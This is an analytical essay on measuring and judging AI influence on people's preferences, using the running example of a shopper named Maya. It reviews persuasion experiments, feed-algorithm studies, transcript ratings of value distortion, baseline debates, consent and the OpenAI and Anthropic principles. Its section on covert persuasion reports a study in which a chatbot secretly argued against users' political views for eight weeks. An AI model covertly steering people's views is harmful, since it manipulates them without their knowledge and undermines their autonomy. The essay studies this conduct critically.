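The groups also differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. Losing different kinds of people from each group may have contributed, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group, those who stayed would have been fonder of AI from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

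In two shorter experiments, the same researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

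Going by the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had chosen AI before the chat, as had about 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. After the chat, the share choosing AI rose by only 2 points in the first group and fell by about 17 in the second. Most of the influence therefore came from the human conversations if the baseline is people's initial choices, but all of it came from the AI if the baseline is a conversation with a person. The comparison with initial choices is rough because the later question offered "a human stranger" instead of another participant.

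### Covert and open persuasion

None of those conversations was an attempt to persuade anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested deliberate influence on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and another used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

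This comparison was also with another use of AI. If the ordinary chatbot affected people's economic views, it could have done so in all three groups, and that effect would largely cancel out in the comparison. Some people may also have changed more than the small average suggests. The average would be the same if every participant had moved by 0.034 standard deviations or if one in ten had moved by 0.34, about as far as people moved after an open conversation, and the rest had not moved at all.

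A penalty proportional to the shift in preferences each one caused would be about ten times as large for the open conversation as for eight weeks of covert argument. Many people would object more to the covert argument, because they had no chance to notice it and answer back.

Some experiments include people who had no conversation or no advice. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of conversation with no conversation. Ordinary informational chats had no detectable effect on people's political positions, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Instructing the model to argue for one side had a large effect.

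*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people decided about a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to a human adviser or getting no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts than the human ones, and participants found them more convincing, but donations did not differ between the groups. The facts may still have changed some people's decisions, because a fact that leads some people to give more and others to give less can leave the average unchanged.

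Other studies have checked how long persuasion lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured the effect of talking to GPT-4o against a group that had no persuasive conversation, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, compared with a non-political conversation with an AI.

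An opinion about a policy depends on both what a person wants and what they believe the policy will do, so it can change without their values changing. These periods are also short compared with the 5.9 years in Maya's case. At a rate of 10% a year, her chance of hearing about the farm took that long to reach the level at which the disclosure passed the natural-values test.

### Switching a feed on and off

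Social media companies can run much longer comparisons because they control what each account sees. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used a comparison that Twitter had started in June 2016. The company had randomly assigned 1% of users to a control group with a chronological feed and 4% to a treatment group with algorithmic recommendations, and it kept them there for the life of the account. It assigned new accounts as soon as people opened them, so some users in the control group had never had the algorithm on that account. People in the treatment group could temporarily turn the recommendations off, but the researchers still counted them as treated so that users' choices wouldn't disturb the random split.

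The study measured how far the algorithm spread political posts, not what users came to want. Still, a permanent control group like this could help estimate natural preferences over several years. It would not be perfectly isolated, because its members would still read posts by people who were exposed to the algorithm.

A later experiment on the same platform, by then called X, did measure political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Because participants had been using different feeds beforehand, they could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and switching it off for people who had used the algorithmic one.

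Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. By Gauthier and colleagues' estimates, it made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It had no detectable effect on their partisanship. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on opinions. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said in a PsyPost article (2026) that they hadn't expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional.

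Part of the explanation is that the algorithm, which showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organizations, also led them to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users still followed these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the chronological feed kept showing them the activists' posts.

Nature Asia's summary of the paper describes the effects as lasting after the algorithm is removed. The evidence for this is good but indirect, because the two experiments involved different people. Those who lost the algorithm had been using it before the study began, while those who gained it had been using the chronological feed, presumably by choice. People who choose a chronological feed may be easier or harder for an algorithm to sway, which could explain some of the asymmetry. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and then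 off for the same users.

If removing an algorithm leaves its effects in place, some earlier reassuring results look weaker. In an article for Bocconi University, Costa recalls a large study with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that such studies couldn't determine whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views. Researchers would see no effect from turning off an algorithm whether it had changed its users years ago or never changed them at all.

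The result also depends on which of two easily confused baselines we use to measure how much X's algorithm has influenced a long-time user. Compared with the same user with the algorithm switched off today, the effect is close to zero. Compared with the same user without the algorithm from the start, the effect of switching it on suggests a difference of about 5 points. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method tries to estimate the second baseline. A real platform could check the average of such estimates against accounts that never had the algorithm, like those Twitter assigned to its control group at sign-up.

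An assistant could have lasting effects in the same way. After hearing about the farm, Maya might subscribe to an animal welfare newsletter and stop following a barbecue channel. If researchers then took her assistant away for a month, the newsletter would still arrive, and her preferences might hardly change. This would show the effect of losing the assistant, not what she would have wanted if she had never had it.

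### Judging influence from transcripts

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied influence without any baseline. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One of the ratings was for the potential for *value judgment distortion*, which arises when users hand their moral judgements over to the assistant. A conversation gets the lowest rating if the assistant helps someone clarify their own values, and the highest if the person systematically relies on it to decide what is right.

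Fewer than one conversation in a thousand got the highest rating for this. Sharma and colleagues also rated the potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that don't fit a person's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, and less than 1% of those about software development did.

They then looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as users writing that they should have listened to their own intuition. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They warn that this doesn't mean there were no such cases, because people who regret following an assistant's guidance may never go back to the chat to mention it. An assistant could also change someone's values so thoroughly that they have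 no regrets, and this method would miss those cases even if everyone came back.

Each rating is based on a single transcript. The researchers had no measure of what users valued beforehand, and no comparison group of similar users who hadn't had the conversation. They acknowledge that a transcript usually doesn't show a person's authentic values, so they mostly measure the potential for distortion. The lack of a comparison group also limits what they can conclude about trends. In conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because the assistant changed, users came to trust it more, or different people were giving feedback.

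Unlike the size of a preference shift, a transcript provides evidence about how an influence worked. Suppose Maya asks about the farm, the assistant answers accurately and leaves the decision to her, and her values change. A rater would probably still find little potential for distortion. If she instead asks whether eating meat makes her a bad person and the assistant declares that it does, the rating would probably be worse, even if she is unmoved and orders the meat. If an experiment measured only how far her preferences moved, the first conversation would rank as the worse one.

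Omissions are harder to find in transcripts. An experiment could detect one without anyone reading the conversation, by showing that the assistant's users were less likely to have learned about the farm than people without an assistant.

### When the control group uses AI too

People without an assistant are becoming hard to find. About 47% of the participants in Shi and colleagues' month-long trial already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week when they joined. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Researchers can't easily stop members of a control group from using an assistant they already have.

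Suppose 10% of people without an assistant would hear about the farm within a year, compared with 50% of people with one. The true effect of having an assistant is then 40 percentage points. Suppose also that a company tests its assistant against a control group whose members can use competitors' assistants, which volunteer the same fact.

| Share of the control group using another assistant | Share of the control group that hears about the farm | Apparent effect of the company's assistant |
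|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40 points |
| 60% | 34% | 16 points |
| 90% | 46% | 4 points |

The company would conclude that its assistant had less and less influence, although the assistant's behavior had not changed. The company's estimate of $p$ would also rise from 10% to 46%, above the 44% that the natural-values test requires. The disclosure would pass because other assistants were already making it. A sensational, one-sided fact could pass the same way if enough assistants repeated it.

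Maya could be influenced by AI even if she never used it. Her sister might hear about the farm from an assistant and mention it at dinner, or a supermarket might stock less meat because assistants had put its other customers off meat. An experiment that takes AI away from a few scattered people leaves these influences in place. It can also miss effects that appear only when a whole network changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds one such effect of chronological feeds in a model of online debate.

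Researchers could try to recruit people who avoid AI, but such people probably differ from Maya in other ways, including how they feel about industrial farming. Records from before chatbots became common avoid that problem, but they come from a time with different food prices and news. Researchers could also assign whole towns at random, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. With only twenty towns, though, a local scandal about one farm could affect the results more than the assistant does. People would also still read websites written with AI.

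A company could withhold one of its assistant's behaviours more easily than it could withhold AI altogether. It could copy Twitter's design by choosing 1% of new accounts at random and having the assistant never volunteer facts about food production to them, while otherwise working normally. Comparing these customers with the rest over several years would show how much the volunteered facts changed people's tastes on average, even if everybody in both groups used AI every day. But it would not show what customers would have found out if they had done their own research, because the baseline is the same assistant without the volunteered facts.

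## Whether the natural path deserves authority

Even if a company solved all of these problems and knew exactly how Maya's preferences would have changed without her assistant, it would still need a reason to treat that path as a standard. The usual reason is roughly that a change in what someone wants is suspect if a system caused it, but not if it would have happened anyway. On this view, comparing people with their natural paths separates bad influence from good because it shows which changes the system caused. Few researchers would defend the argument this simply, but a penalty on induced shifts makes sense only if something close to it is true.

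### Influence that people go looking for

People pay tutors and therapists to change them. Carroll and colleagues list education and therapy among the fields that use influence, along with advertising, political campaigns and government units that nudge citizens toward better habits. Some institutions treat influence as a duty. Kanwal and Tran trace to Aristotle the idea that education should shape what pupils want, and they point out that public health treats a taste for smoking as something to change.

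Suppose an app teaches a boy to read, and over a year his rating of reading rises from 3 to 8. Another app raises a girl's rating of collecting its digital coins from 3 to 8. Without the apps, both ratings would have stayed at 3. The induced shift is 5 in both cases, but most parents would welcome the first app and delete the second.

A defender could exempt changes that someone asked for. People in therapy asked to change, while Bob only wanted something to watch. This exception is sensible, but it depends on the client's request, which isn't part of the baseline. It also doesn't cover the boy, who may have wanted nothing to do with reading, or Maya, who asked for help choosing a box, not deciding how she feels about farms.

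### One set of numbers, several stories

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point formally. Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, has the same ratings as Bob. She also has the same baseline, because neither of them changes if the system does nothing. A formula built from these quantities must therefore give the same recommendation for both.

Suppose the same system might deal with either Bob or Diana. Carroll and colleagues argue that if it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no single general objective will get both cases right. They expect real systems to face this problem constantly. Everything a social media feed shows will influence people somehow, and its designers would need one objective that handles hobbies, holidays and political parties acceptably.

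The example is less decisive than it looks, because it isn't obvious that the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues worry about paternalism here, and in their table of results they label leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. A clearer case might be a smoker who resents every reminder to quit but, for a while after each one, is glad of it and wants more. If his ratings are the same as Bob and Diana's, the formal problem is the same, but many people who would leave Diana on the couch would want the system to keep reminding him.

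A critic could answer that the numbers match only because the model leaves out whatever makes the cases differ. Adding nicotine to the description of the smoker and deceit to the description of the conspiracy videos would make them different problems. Carroll and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete, but reply that designers would have to represent everything morally relevant and get people to express it in their ratings, which is very hard in practice. But a critic who makes this objection has already given up the argument for the baseline, because the objection distinguishes the cases by something other than distance from the natural path. Nicotine helps to explain why someone has a preference, and deceit is a way of changing one.

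### Who else is shaping the natural path

A change that would have happened anyway can be just as bad as one a system causes. Suppose a cult has a 90% chance of recruiting Maya this month. On the matching test, an assistant that talks her into joining today departs from her natural path by only 0.1. An assistant whose warning keeps her out for certain departs from it by 0.9.

A natural path can be bad even when no recruiter is involved. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which people form by fitting their wants to what they can get. His title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to be content, because the fox's tastes change without its choosing or noticing.

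The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a much more serious case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They were severely malnourished but had not thought of themselves as malnourished, and they had felt no anger about their situation because they had known no other. After a government consciousness-raising programme reached them, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

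An assistant could disclose to people that their water is unsafe. Without the programme, the women would probably have gone on as they were, so a designer who penalized departures from their natural path would have penalized the programme. Separating beliefs from wants would deal with the change in what they believed about their health, but not with their anger, which was also new.

Adapting to circumstances isn't always a sign of harm. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences formed this way are rational, and that we can identify these by whether the person endorses them. Someone who gives up on a football career at thirty and comes to love coaching has adapted to what is possible and may have no complaint. We can't distinguish the coach from the villagers by their natural paths, because each path contains whatever preferences the person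 has.

Kanwal and Tran accept this limit on their proposal. They say a baseline of no intervention is appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient where people's existing paths include harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, a system may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency.

Outside influences have also shaped Maya's taste for meat. Suppose she would rate the meat box at 7 if no company had tried to influence her. Supermarket advertising adds 2 and a video feed full of barbecues adds 1, bringing her rating to 10. If her assistant cancels the adverts' effect by explaining how they work, her rating falls to 8. Measured against having no assistant, this is an induced shift of 2, but it brings her closer to what she would have wanted without any of these companies. The feed's designers could likewise choose a baseline that removes the feed and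 keeps the assistant, so each company would count the other's influence as natural. Older systems probably have such effects already. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized.

Designers could try to remove advertising, addiction and deprivation from the baseline. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, discuss earlier attempts to clean up preferences, for instance by ignoring choices that people make while addicted. They argue that each attempt relies on an outside judgement about which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as full information. The same problem arises with the baseline. Designers who exclude cigarette advertising but keep a sister's opinions have already separated good influences from bad, which the baseline was supposed to help them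 do.

A better defence of the natural path is that it spreads influence across many sources, whether or not those sources are good. Maya's values come from her sister, her school, some adverts and the occasional documentary, and none of them alone determines what she values. An assistant with a hundred million users could push all of them in the same direction at once. Someone might reasonably prefer a mix of influences, many of them poor, to a single influence that is usually right. This is a serious reason to limit how far one company may shift the values of a whole population. But it is a weak reason to withhold one fact from Maya, and it gives little support to a natural path on which three large platforms already have most of the influence.

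### Caution without authority

A defender of the penalty could reply that the 2022 paper never claimed the natural path was ideal, and that staying near safe shifts is a way to be careful with a system whose effects nobody fully understands. This is mostly fair, although the paper did start from an ideal, the omniscient user.

Whether caution favours the natural path depends on the odds. Let $g$ be the share of a system's induced changes that people would welcome, and suppose that an unwelcome change does $c$ times as much harm as a welcome one does good. Blocking every induced change is then better than allowing them all if

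$$(1-g)\,c > g.$$

For a feed that earns more by making people predictable, $g$ might be 0.2, so blocking is better if $c$ is above 0.25. For an assistant that checks its facts and mostly answers questions, $g$ might be 0.9, so blocking is better only if $c$ is above 9. These numbers are invented, but they show why a precaution that suits video feeds may not suit disclosures. The worse people's natural paths are, the more good a welcome change does, which lowers $c$. In Nussbaum's village, a system that stayed close to the natural path as a precaution would have risked the women's health.

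When used as a precaution, the baseline has no authority of its own. Distance from it is a rough sign of risk, and the usefulness of that sign depends on $g$. To estimate $g$, designers need some other way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

### Asking people how they want to change

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin object to using the random feed to define natural change because they think designers should learn people's meta-preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they describe someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't, and someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender would help him if it gave him a taste for mushrooms, and could trap him in a preference he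 doesn't want if it prevented him from acquiring one.

People also care about what changes them. Ashton and Franklin say that people generally like to develop through knowledge and experience they have sought out, whereas manipulation is a deliberate change that someone else makes without permission. In their view, manipulation doesn't have to be secret, since a person can know exactly how a technique works and still fall for it.

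Meta-preferences can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a reward function rate the move from one cognitive state to another. Let $m$ be the value that tired Diana places on becoming someone who wants to exercise. By her present values, which match Bob's, a single nudge scores $-100 + m$ and being left alone scores 10, so she favours the nudge if $m$ is above 110. If Bob has a low opinion of conspiracy theorists, the value $m$ he places on becoming one is negative, and the system should leave him alone.

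Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone should ask that person first. They compare this with film classification, which warns people about a film's content so that they can avoid reactions they don't want. A recommender could also tell people what it has inferred about their tastes. Someone wrongly listed as loving 1970s musicals could then correct it, and the recommender could treat last week's viewing as an anomaly.

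Consent deals with several of the cases in which the disclosure tests failed. The man who asked his clinic's assistant about the gene for Huntington's disease agreed to hear the answer, and his sister refused. The man hoping for promotion at the chemical company would probably agree to hear about the illnesses, however well the company had hidden them. Consent also doesn't depend on whether people would learn the fact anyway, because Maya can agree to hear a fact that only her assistant has discovered.

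But it is harder to ask permission for a disclosure than for a film. If the assistant asks Maya whether she wants to hear something that may put her off this farm, it has already told her much of it. It could instead ask, when she first sets it up, whether she wants to hear about animal welfare when she shops for food. It would have to ask every customer, whatever they buy, because asking only the customers of bad farms would reveal that those farms were bad. Even then, Maya might agree without being able to imagine caring about farms as much as she soon will.

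A more basic weakness, according to Ashton and Franklin, is that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their agreement. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences do seem more stable than preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without affecting their wish to be healthy, but changing that wish may take something as serious as a chronic illness.

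Suppose Maya's assistant spends the spring praising people who face uncomfortable facts, and in June she agrees to hear everything. To find out whether the assistant caused her to agree, we would have to ask whether she would have agreed without it, which applies the same baseline to her meta-preferences. Asking what she thinks of her meta-preferences doesn't help, because the assistant could have influenced that too. Designers could instead record her meta-preferences on the day she signs up, but then the assistant would hold her to them even if she later changed her mind for good reasons.

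Consent therefore replaces the baseline for ordinary disclosures, but designers still need the baseline as a safeguard. Using it this way takes much less work, because they would have to watch a few attitudes that change slowly instead of estimating $p$, the chance that someone would have learned a fact anyway, for every fact an assistant might mention.

### Judging how a change comes about

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, from 2023, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann's main criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and how free they remain to slow, redirect or stop it.

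If Maya asks about the farm, reads the inspection reports and thinks about them for a week, she is directing the change herself. If the assistant shows her a photograph of an injured animal just before she signs, she has little chance to direct it. A feed that gradually fills with farm footage falls in between, since she can stop watching but may not notice that her tastes are changing. None of these judgements depends on her natural path, just as a cult's methods are no less objectionable if her natural path would have led to it recruiting her.

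Ammann counts blocking legitimate change as a harm in its own right. This can happen through *value collapse*, in which a simple measure crowds out the richer value it was meant to represent. Suppose the assistant has a record that Maya wants the most protein for her money, and ranks every supplier that way. If she sees food only through that ranking, she may stop noticing anything else about it and lose the chance to discover that she cares how farms treat animals, even if the assistant never lies to her or refuses a question. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same argument, warns in its abstract that such risks already exist and are likely to grow as AI advances.

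This half of the account needs a baseline, because whether an assistant has prevented a change depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Maya had an 80% chance of finding the inspection report and the assistant's summary of suppliers cut that to zero, the assistant blocked something. If she would never have found the report, the assistant's silence blocked nothing, and self-determination alone doesn't settle whether it owed her the information. The baseline has a smaller role here than in a penalty, because it shows only how the assistant changed Maya's chances. Whether that change was acceptable depends on a separate judgement about the process.

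Judging the process requires some record of why people want what they want. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking of career above relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They propose *thick models of value*, which would represent the reasons behind preferences and help distinguish drift or manipulation from changes a person would endorse after further thought. Such a model could record whether Maya now rates the meat box at 2 because of what she learned about the animals or because a photograph left her feeling sick.

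Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. The test of what someone would endorse after further thought also relies on a counterfactual. Nobody can observe what Maya would endorse if she had longer to think, just as nobody can observe what she would have preferred if she had never had an assistant.

### Governing the whole trajectory

Kanwal and Tran propose to govern the whole course of a person's preferences instead of approving or rejecting single changes. They define a *trajectory* as the sequence, step by step, of the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the AI's action and how the system presents information. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The system tries to do what it estimates is best for the person's well-being over the trajectory, within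 five constraints.

| Constraint | What it limits | What it uses for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | A fixed tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences | Other courses of events that were readily available |
| Bounded influence | The size and speed of preference changes | The person's path under a reference policy |
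| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | The person's own errors one step earlier |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what the person wants | Not specified in a formula |

Only bounded influence uses a reference path like the one Carroll and colleagues defined. Leaving it out of the other constraints has a cost, which is easiest to see with inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran describe its tolerance as the amount of conflict that the system may induce, but their formula adds up all the conflict a person experiences:

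$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the disagreement between layers at time $t$, given the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and situation $s_t$. The factor $\gamma$ can give less weight to later disagreement, and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance for total conflict is 10. Maya is torn between her job and her family, and her total would be 12 without an assistant. An assistant that helped her reduce it to 11 would still break the rule. Her untroubled neighbour's total would be 1 without an assistant, so an assistant could add 9 and still comply. To hold an assistant responsible only for the conflict it causes, designers would have to subtract the conflict the person would have had without it.

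Empowerment under uncertainty may be more useful to a company that can't predict how Maya would react to the facts about the farm. The assistant could recommend a contract she can cancel every month. If she heard about the farm in March, she could change boxes in April instead of spending the rest of the year with one she rates at 2. As long as the monthly contract costs no more, the assistant can tell that it is better for her without estimating $p$. It would still have to decide whether to mention the farm.

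Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints reflect value judgements and are not the only reasonable ones. Once a model includes changing preferences, someone has to decide which changes are improvements. They also suggest that the safeguards should grow with a system's influence, so a simple ordering tool that Maya used twice a year might need few, while an assistant that remembered her for a decade would need more.

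### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

The companies that make the most widely used assistants have chosen written principles over formulas. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version of the company's description of how its models should behave, organized around five values that include human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Being honest and transparent includes telling the truth about the model's knowledge, actions and doubts.

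Neither definition refers to what a person would have wanted without AI. "Strengthening" does imply a comparison, but of how well people can choose, not what they choose. Whichever box Maya ordered, telling her about the farm could count as strengthening because she would understand her options better.

Earlier statements from OpenAI support the same view. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company committed not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and promised ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. That promise would cover the broken refrigeration in the van but probably not the conditions on the farm. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compared the models to a human assistant of high integrity, who avoids steering people with an agenda and helps them make their own best decisions.

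In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Maya's case is difficult because knowing about the farm would help her understand the choice, but she didn't ask, and the knowledge would lead her to a box that is worse by her present values.

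Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out considerations for its model Claude to weigh. Anthropic says that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test but can also work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few high-stakes matters. It asks Claude to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this, and not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Anthropic also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

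These rules concern the process, and applying them to Maya doesn't require a natural path. An assistant could comfortably tell her that it mentioned the farm because she was about to commit for a year. An assistant would find it harder to admit that it had waited until she was about to sign and then picked the most upsetting photograph it could find.

Anthropic uses something like a no-AI baseline for a different purpose. When Claude weighs the risk that an answer could help someone do harm, one consideration is how much its help adds to what is freely available. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, because refusing to repeat widely available information protects hardly anyone. It makes much less sense for facts that might change what Maya wants, because the information she couldn't easily find elsewhere may be the most useful thing the assistant can offer.

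Edelman and colleagues classify OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's earlier method of training on written principles as ways of stating values in plain text and relying on a language model to interpret them. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and to need constant patching. Written principles also can't show whether an assistant lives up to them. To find out whether ChatGPT strengthens people's ability to choose for themselves, OpenAI would have to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who use another assistant, or none.
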